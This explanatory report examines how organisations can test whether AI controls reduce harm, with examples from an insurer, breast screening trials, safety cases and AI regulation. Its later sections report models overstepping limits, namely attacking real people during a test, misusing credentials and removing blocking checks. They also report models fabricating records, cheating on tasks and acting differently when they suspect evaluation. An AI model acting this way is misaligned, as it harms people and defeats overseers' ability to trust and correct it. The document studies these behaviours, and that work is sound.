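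In other ways, AI controls are easier to test than surgical ones. Urbach and colleagues had data on more than 200,000 operations and still couldn't tell whether the fall in deaths was real, because deaths were rare. They also couldn't endanger patients to see whether a team would notice. The insurer's errors are more common, and it can seed as many more as it likes, provided it removes them before any letters go out. It can rerun the same seeded drafts through its guardrail in an afternoon. Testing the handlers takes longer because they have to read the drafts, and they may start to recognise some of them if the insurer reuses them. The insurer could therefore recheck its guardrail after every update, but it would probably test its handlers less often and rely for a while on a catch rate measured with an older model.

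## How can an organisation test whether its controls work?

To test a control, an organisation compares the harm that occurs with the control to the harm that occurs without it. It should make several decisions before it collects any data, because once the results are in it can easily pick the measure on which its control looks best. The insurer's plan for testing its claims handler would fit on one page:

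| Decision | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Which harm? | A customer gets a wrong decision on a claim |
| How should the control reduce it? | The handler compares each draft with the policy and the evidence, and corrects it before the letter goes out |
| What will the insurer measure? | Wrong decisions per 10,000 letters, judged by senior staff who don't know what the handler did |
| What result is a pass? | At least 10 fewer wrong decisions per 10,000 letters |
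| Compared with what? | The same guardrail without a handler |
| What are the costs? | The handler's hours, delayed letters, and correct drafts that the handler spoils |
| When will the insurer repeat the test? | After any change to the model, the handlers' work or the kind of claim, and otherwise every six months |

The second row can make an experiment unnecessary, because a handler who can't see the policy wording can't compare a draft with it. The pass mark should reflect the cost of the control and the seriousness of the harm. If the handler costs $6,000 a month and a wrong decision does about $600 of damage, the handler has to prevent at least 10 wrong decisions a month to cover that cost. Putting a price on harm is uncomfortable, but an insurer that won't set a pass mark before the test will probably accept whatever result it gets.

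The comparison has to match the insurer's decision. The insurer is deciding whether to keep the handler, so it has to compare results with and without the handler, leaving the guardrail in place in both cases. Comparing the full set of controls with no controls would credit the handler with catching errors that the guardrail stopped.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that an organisation act only when its confidence in a decision, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold set in advance. The threshold should be higher when a mistake could injure people. They deliberately don't say how to calculate confidence, so a company can't apply their formula as it stands, but they give a useful hypothetical example of why the evidence matters.

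In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI system, and each finds it 94% accurate on its own patients. Hospital A randomised the system's introduction, which lets it compare results with earlier care. It also records when clinicians overrule the system and watches for changes in its errors. Hospital B let clinicians use the system wherever they found it helpful and kept no comparison group. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to keep the system. Hospital B's patients may be benefiting just as much, but the hospital can't show it or go back and collect the missing data.

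A system's accuracy figure is also a poor guide to what happens when people use it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The insurer therefore has to test its handlers and its AI system together. It should also save the original drafts, the policy wording and the handlers' changes from the first day, because most of the tests below depend on them.

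### Seeded errors

The quickest way to estimate a catch rate is to insert known errors. The insurer takes 100 correct drafts, puts an error in each, mixes them in with real drafts and counts how many of the altered drafts the handler rejects. A colleague removes the altered drafts that the handler missed before any letters go out.

If the handler catches 50, the best estimate of the catch rate is 50%, but a different 100 errors would have given a slightly different count. With *p* as the share caught and *n* as the number of seeded errors, the approximate 95% interval is

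***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)**

Here that is 0.5 ± 0.098, or about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many seeded errors.

The formula doesn't work when a control catches every seeded error, because it gives an interval of zero width. A control that misses 3% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97^100), so a control that catches all 100 seeded errors could still have a miss rate as high as about 3%.

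These intervals account for chance, but not for differences between seeded and real errors, which are usually the bigger problem. People who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. If 80 of the 100 seeded errors are easy, this reviewer will catch about 74 of the 100, but only 18% of the real errors that get past the guardrail.

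The insurer can reduce this problem by copying real errors from past complaints and appeals, running them through the guardrail, and testing the handler only on those that get through. This still leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

The number of seeded errors also affects the result. About 1% of the drafts that reach the handler are wrong, and adding 100 wrong drafts in a month would roughly double that. People tend to find errors more easily when errors are common, so the test would overstate how well the handler normally catches them. Adding 10 a month would be more realistic, but the insurer would need ten months to collect 100 results.

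Telling handlers about the test is fairer and may also make them take more care. If it does, the seeding itself becomes a control, and the insurer would have to continue it to keep the benefit.

### Running a control silently

An organisation can run a new guardrail on real cases without letting it block anything. The guardrail records what it would have flagged, and staff check those cases afterwards. The insurer's filter from the earlier example would produce 590 flags in a month, 490 of them false alarms, and staff would need about 100 hours to check them. They would then see how many of the 100 real errors the handler had caught without the filter, which is the best available measure of what the filter would add.

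Measuring the errors that the filter misses takes more work, because they are scattered among the 9,410 drafts it passed. If staff check 1,000 of those drafts and find 11 wrong, the filter's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A vendor that reports only how many flags were correct has left out the missed errors.

The handlers must not see the flags during the test, or their decisions will no longer show what they would have done alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, hid the AI system's results from the radiologists. But any case with a risk score above a preset level went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had picked it out. Without such a step, an organisation that runs a control silently may learn about a mistake and let it stand. The insurer could likewise have a second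 team check the flagged drafts after the handler has decided but before the letters go out.

A silent test shows what a control detects but can overstate what it would prevent. Once the control starts interrupting work, people may learn to dismiss its warnings, and AI agents may look for ways around it.

### Removing one layer at a time

In a test copy of its system, the insurer can run the same 200 wrong drafts through different combinations of controls. It needs a fresh group of handlers for each run that includes review, because people remember drafts they have seen. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example, the results would be:

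| Controls switched on | Wrong drafts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Guardrail only | 100 |
| Handler only | 100 |
| Guardrail and handler | 82 |

Switching off either control alone lets through 18 more errors, but switching off both lets through 118 more, because each control can catch most of the errors that the other catches. A manager who had tested only one control at a time might expect just 36. An organisation should therefore include a run with every control off. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five controls can be switched on and off in 32 ways.

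A test copy is often the only place to see how a model would behave without safeguards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards which block actions in real use limit what the company can learn about that behaviour.

Some layers are easier to test separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI developer that pays people to try to get past its safeguards. If the developer banned their accounts, as it would ban real offenders, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts after a ban. The approach is sensible, but it relies on the developer combining the two results correctly.

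### Randomised and staggered introduction

A randomised test in live use avoids most of the artificiality. The insurer's software could send a random half of the drafts that pass the guardrail to a handler for review and the other half straight to customers. Because the split is random, the two groups should be alike apart from the review.

The drawback is the number of decisions required. Let *p*₁ be the share of wrong decisions without the handler and *p*₂ the share with the handler. The number needed in each group is approximately

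***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if a handler makes no difference, 5% of such trials would still appear to show one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the trial's chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if one exists.

If the handler cuts wrong decisions from 1.0% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 decisions per group, or roughly one month of the insurer's work in total. But if the guardrail and the handler tend to miss the same errors, as in the earlier example, the handler cuts wrong decisions only to 0.82%, and the insurer needs about 44,000 per group. The number rises this much because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two error rates.

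Filling two groups of 44,000 claims would take nearly nine months. Experts would then have to decide all 88,000 claims from scratch to find the wrong decisions, which would take almost 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. The vendor might have replaced the model twice by then.

Testing a reviewer who corrects finished drafts takes much less work. The log holds the draft that the customer would otherwise have received, so the insurer can compare it with the final decision, and experts need to judge only the drafts that the handler changed. If the handler catches 18 errors in a month and also stops 6% of the correct drafts, experts have to judge about 600 drafts, which takes about 100 hours. The 95% interval for 18 prevented errors is about 11 to 28, which would meet the pass mark of 10, provided that the handler turned no correct drafts into wrong decisions. The experts should see both versions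 without knowing which one the AI system wrote.

This method misses any effect on other people, such as staff who enter claim details less carefully because someone will check the result. Only a comparison with unreviewed work could reveal such an effect.

Some controls can't vary from draft to draft. Training, for instance, changes how a handler treats every draft, so the insurer would have to randomise handlers instead. Because a handler's decisions resemble one another, each extra draft from the same handler adds less information. The required number of drafts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of drafts per handler and ρ measures the resemblance. With 500 drafts per handler, a ρ of only 0.002 doubles the number required.

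In a staggered introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, every office eventually gets the control, but in random order. Sánchez mentions one that tested AI in four stroke centres. This design suits an organisation that has already decided to adopt a control but can't start everywhere at once. Because more offices have the control as time passes, a change in the weather or a better model can be mistaken for the control's effect, so the analysis has to compare offices within the same month.

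### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that researchers can test an AI workflow on outcomes that matter to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

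The trial therefore partly tested removing a human control, the second reader, from lower-risk examinations. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0.

A screening programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group.

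The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse than the old if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference this small could easily be chance. Screening with AI detected a larger share of all the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

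The same design would suit the insurer's manager who wants to drop the second review of windscreen claims. The manager would decide how many extra wrong letters the insurer could tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies below that number. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a trial that is too small will nearly always produce that result.

The MASAI trial compared two randomly chosen groups on an outcome that affected fewer than 2 women in 1,000. The insurer's errors are several times more common, so a similar comparison may work for them. Srivastava and Sah argue that such comparisons are rarely a meaningful way to test a safety claim, which is probably true for very rare failures.

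The trial also shows how quickly a result can become outdated. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The radiologists used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 and finds that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. There was no real difference for interval cancers. The change looks like an improvement, but a hospital that installs the new version is no longer using quite the procedure that the trial tested, because the score determines how many radiologists read an examination.

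The people using an AI system change as well. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. It was a before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, an insurer that measured its handlers' catch rate in their first month with an AI system shouldn't assume the rate will hold for years.

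### Learning from incidents

Incident analysis starts with a harm and works backwards to the controls that should have stopped it. It can uncover problems that no tester imagined, and every incident provides a realistic case for later tests. But it can't measure what share of errors a control catches, because the errors that the control stopped never became incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated one of its own tests after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated simulations of the situation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack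 would harm real people.

These reruns are good evidence that the model was not merely confused, but weaker evidence of how often it would behave this way outside a simulation. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as an important sign of a fault even when the model writes that nothing is real.

An organisation that adds a control after an incident should also test it on ordinary cases, because a rule that blocks one bad payment may delay hundreds of good ones. Fixes also need checking when they follow from the work of red teams, the people an organisation asks to look for weaknesses. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming is merely a performance unless someone tracks each finding, fixes it and verifies that the fix causes no new problems. They also criticise most red teams for testing only the AI model, when many failures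 come from how a model, its users and its surroundings interact.

### Safety cases

The insurer may have a seeded test of its handler, a silent test of its filter and two incident reports. A safety case combines such results into "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes this definition from a British defence standard.

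*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The insurer might claim that fewer than 100 wrong letters a month reach customers. Its evidence could be that the guardrail stops at least half of all errors and the handler at least 15% of the rest. With 200 errors a month, at most 85 would get through, so the claim holds. But this argument assumes that the AI system makes no more than 200 errors a month. If a new kind of insurance claim raised that number to 300, about 128 could get through even if both controls worked as well as before. If the insurer writes the assumption down, it will know to monitor how many errors the AI system makes.

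Clymer and colleagues describe a much more demanding case, in which a hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale misuse below a set threshold. The developer estimates the risk without the AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. To estimate the effect of the safeguards, it measures how long its red team needs to get harmful answers, then asks how many amateurs would give up if they needed as long.

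The case depends on several assumptions that the developer has to defend. The red team must be at least as capable as real offenders and make similar requests, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. Some of the numbers in the risk estimate come from surveys of experts, so the estimate can look more precise than it is.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers of advanced models:

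1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards that the developer plans to use.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

AISI also advises developers to have outsiders gather or check the evidence. The steps concern deliberate misuse, but the insurer could follow them with few changes. AISI has tested many safeguards and recommends these steps, but no trial has shown that developers who follow them do less harm.

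A safety case can easily become another untested control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the organisation had already decided. The paper also discusses an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases. It replies that a good safety case includes collecting evidence throughout development.

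It helps to have outsiders review the safety case, which is the organisation's argument that its system is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that independent reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The reviewers attributed these gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. The people who write a safety case want to release the product, so they have less reason than an outsider to look for such gaps.

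A sound case can become invalid when the underlying model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many organisations build on another company's model, which may change without notice. The insurer should record the model version with every draft and repeat its seeded-error tests whenever the version changes. It should also repeat them on a schedule, in case the vendor changes the model but not the version number.

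### Rare disasters, ethics and people who adapt

Counting failures can't establish that a disaster is extremely unlikely. To show with 95% confidence that at most one decision in a million fails, the insurer would need about three million decisions without a failure, which would take 25 years at its present volume. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software.

An organisation can search for the conditions that would cause a rare failure. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to find situations in which its models misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The company can then test whether its safeguards would detect and contain this behaviour. These tests give some idea of how well a safeguard works in such situations,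 but not of how often those situations arise.

Withholding a safeguard from half of a group is hard to justify when there are good reasons to think it prevents serious harm. The MASAI researchers kept a radiologist involved in every woman's screening, and they checked the results from the first 80,033 women for signs that AI was reducing detection. The insurer can protect its customers more easily, by holding the letters in both groups until experts have checked them and corrected the wrong ones. The test would then measure errors instead of harm to customers, but nobody would lose a valid claim because of it.

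Offenders adapt to controls, so the guardrail's catch rate on last year's forged invoices will probably overstate how well it will do next year. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release, searches black markets and social media for new ways around them, and acts before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. They assume the developer can act within a month. The insurer could pay someone to attempt new forgeries every few months, which would cost little compared with paying real forged invoices.

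### Models that suspect a test

Claims handlers may work harder when they suspect a test, and AI models can change their behaviour too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately underperform in a test.

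A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for publishing figures on how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but very little on how much, or in which direction, this changes its behaviour. A small experiment with a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that it could complete by cheating, but in 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

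OpenAI's researchers found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real use of its coding tool, although one would expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' output expressed suspicion of a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

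The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings heeded the warning in 61% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions heeded it in only 23%, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. But the study shows that an organisation can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that real behaviour is a little worse than the test result.

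The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use. More realistic tests help too, although OpenAI warns that newer models may recognise a setting as artificial when earlier ones did not. Models can recognise even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated replies from other software are inconsistent.

An insurer shouldn't assume that an AI system drafting its letters behaves the same way in tests as in live work, even though the system may have little reason to behave differently. The insurer can build test cases from real claims and give more weight to silent tests on live work. It can also copy peralice's method and run the same claims twice, adding a sentence about a test the second time. A large difference in the error rate would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because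 the system may have treated both runs as tests.

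## What proof do laws and standards require, and should controls wait for it?

Most AI laws and standards require an organisation to have controls or describe them, but very few require it to show that the controls reduce harm. An insurer could satisfy nearly all of these rules even if the claims handler checking its drafts missed most of the wrong ones. Like the insurer, lawmakers must therefore decide whether to require a control before anyone has shown that it works.

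### A scale of proof

The four claims the insurer could make about its reviewer are also a way to sort rules. An organisation can satisfy the weakest with a document, such as a policy on human review. Stricter rules require the control to exist, or require records showing that it ran. The strictest require evidence that it reduced harm.

The table applies this scale to four articles of the EU AI Act and to five other texts. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards body. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a service company's controls. SB 53 is a California law on the most advanced AI models. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is guidance for organisations that use AI agents.

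| Law or standard | Status in December 2026 | Proof it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (risk management) | Postponed | Documents and test results, with remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 12 (record-keeping) | Postponed | A system that can keep logs |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Postponed | A design that lets people oversee the system |
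| AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy) | Postponed | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A management process that exists and runs |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommends assessing whether controls are effective |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Voluntary, though customers often demand it | Controls that ran over a period |
| SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Published documents, and compliance with them |
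| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Controls that exist, with advice to test them |

A rule low on the scale can be enough for a fixed limit, such as the insurer's $1,000 cap on payments, because an inspector mainly needs to confirm that the limit holds. Inspecting a human reviewer in the same way would reveal very little.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or set health insurance prices. The insurer's system drafts decisions about roofs and windscreens, so it is probably not high-risk. If the insurer also bought a system to price health insurance, the company selling it would be the provider and the insurer, as the user, would be the deployer.

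Article 9 comes closest to requiring proof about harm. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, but the provider both chooses the thresholds and judges the remaining risk. The article covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information, so a provider could test its pricing model thoroughly without finding out whether the insurer's staff notice the model's mistakes.

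Under Article 9, providers must also consider how the Act's requirements interact when they apply together. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing shared failures, but it does not require anyone to measure what two controls both miss. A provider might comply by adding a paragraph to its risk file.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it runs. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months and deployers to monitor the system. The Act doesn't specify how many records anyone should read, so the insurer's manager, who read 1% of decisions and found about 2 errors in 200, might well have complied.

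Article 14, on human oversight, as worded on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply a system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled" to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still defer to the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that regulators would find a duty of awareness hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. At the insurer, one such cause could be a handler's daily target for clearing drafts, which the provider cannot change.

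For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two people comparing the same pair of photographs tend to make the same mistakes, and the Act does not require anyone to count how often both confirm a wrong match.

The law leaves the details of "effective" oversight to technical standards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* calls this worrying because standards bodies must define meaningful oversight in a way that justifies the reassurance the law already promises. The paper cites an earlier warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

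Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to state the figure in the instructions for use. Buyers can use that figure to compare products, but the insurer can't tell from it how accurate its decisions will be once its own staff start accepting and changing the system's answers.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, such as hiring software. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The amendment did not reword the four articles.

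One stated reason for the delay was the lack of agreed ways to prove compliance. The technical standards were late, and so was the setting up of national authorities to check companies against them. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date risked raising costs more than was justified.

Some systems may never have to comply. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the tool stays exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Before the final vote, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole". He said it gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, since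 those would otherwise face the most obligations.

The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. AI vendors update their products often, so many tools could lose the exemption within a year or two. But a vendor that wants to keep it has a reason not to fix a weak safeguard, because redesigning the system could trigger all the postponed duties at once.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the same law for doing too little to relieve companies. Raposo argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Nobody can settle this argument yet by measuring how much harm the four articles prevent, because no company has had to comply with them.

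Other parts of the Act do apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the bans on certain uses, the rules for general-purpose models, the transparency rules and the duty on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of AI. Lawmakers have just weakened the literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Under the amended article, they must "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee any particular level. An insurer could probably comply by showing staff a training video, even if they learned nothing from it.

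The lawmakers' explanation cites data on how much the old duty burdened companies, particularly small ones, but none on whether it reduced mistakes. Lawmakers can therefore drop a requirement with as little evidence about its benefits as they had when they adopted it.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is much more demanding. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, the provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and must correct any reported misuse. According to an explanatory passage, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider that could show only that it had installed a filter would seem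 not to meet this standard.

This is the clearest demand for proof of results among the rules discussed here. It suits this harm because a tester can try to produce a banned image and usually see straight away whether the filter failed. However, the law sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". If regulators rely on the phrase about the state of the art, companies may defend their filters by pointing out that competitors use the same ones.

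### Voluntary standards and auditors' reports

Organisations not covered by the EU's rules can mostly choose what to prove. Bengio and colleagues found that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the insurer would have to assess its AI risks, choose controls, justify leaving out any control the standard lists, audit itself and correct any problems it found. It would also have to verify that it had treated the risks effectively, but the standard lets it choose how to verify this. The certificate covers how the insurer manages AI, so two certified insurers could still send out very different numbers of wrong letters.

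A SOC 2 report provides stronger evidence on a narrower question. A Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures they found. A clean Type 2 report could establish that a handler had decided on every draft before the letter went out, but a handler who never saw the policy wording would still pass. Accountants designed SOC 2 for matters such as security and privacy. The part closest to covering wrong claim decisions is optional, and it addresses whether processing is complete and accurate.

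The NIST framework is more direct, recommending that organisations regularly assess the effectiveness of their existing controls, taking into account reports of errors and the effects on the people concerned. To do this well, the insurer would have to find out how many wrong letters its reviewer stops. But nobody certifies that a company follows the framework, so the insurer could adopt its vocabulary and skip this step.

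Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, set points at which a person must approve its actions, and test it before and after release. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking that human oversight stays effective. This is sensible because approval can quickly become a habit. Like NIST's advice, it depends on the organisation wanting to find out whether its controls work.

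### California's law on frontier developers

SB 53 applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, it broke only a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

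This is a gain because it gets developers to operate the controls they promise, but it does less to improve the promises themselves. A developer's framework must describe its approach to several subjects, including using outsiders to assess whether its safeguards are effective, but the law does not require the outside assessment. The law also penalises developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to write "may consider" where it would once have written "will".

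The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The breach of Services Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, because California's definition mainly covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency about that breach.

### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

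In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, and said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the veto as one example of a wider demand for proof before regulation. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a government that waits for it may never get it, because the companies that hold most of it have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers lost the chance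 to learn from the incident.

They also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases. There is also no data on events that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped engineers discount safety warnings before it exploded. Companies that regulation would affect also employ or fund many AI researchers. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

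Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a particular use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information and usually cost much less.

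They list 15 such rules, including risk assessments by independent outsiders, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, neither the EU nor any of the six countries they reviewed had fully adopted a requirement for independent risk assessments.

People who call for evidence-based policy also have a serious argument. Casper and colleagues quote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which holds that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". A mandatory control that doesn't work uses money and attention that could have gone to one that does, and it falsely reassures the public. A legal requirement is also even harder to drop than a company rule.

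Supporters of this position could reasonably accept several kinds of evidence about AI, not only randomised trials. Health policy relies on trials and patient data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. While they wait for evidence, supporters can ask governments to protect outside researchers from legal threats and to make developers test models before release, disclose their safety practices and report harm. They can also agree in advance what a government should do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise may still agree on how to respond to it.

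Casper and colleagues call the 2024 article's proposals unworkably vague, and they criticise five of its authors for not disclosing ties to companies. The disclosure complaint is fair and gives readers a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the claim that a bad rule can do harm.

The two sides agree that developers should disclose more, outsiders should test more, and companies should report incidents. Both also accept that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They differ mainly over how much evidence should come before a costly or restrictive rule, and how to treat a danger that nobody has yet observed.

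Controls such as human review complicate the distinction between the two kinds of rule. A law that makes a person approve every AI-drafted refusal looks like process regulation because it regulates how the insurer works. Yet it could take thousands of hours a year, reviewers can make results worse, and the approvals would be poor evidence that the review works. A law that made the insurer publish how many seeded errors its reviewers catch would take far less time and reveal much more. The case for acting without proof is strong for rules like the second, because their purpose is to produce proof, and weaker for rules that prescribe a particular safeguard.

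Casper and colleagues may also be too relaxed about paperwork. They call the downside of making some companies register models unnecessarily practically negligible, which seems right for a single registration form. But nine of their 15 rules require documentation. They expect documents to change behaviour because courts, regulators and the public can examine them. New York's law on hiring software shows how little a disclosure rule achieves when few employers publish and the city hardly checks.

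### Provisional controls

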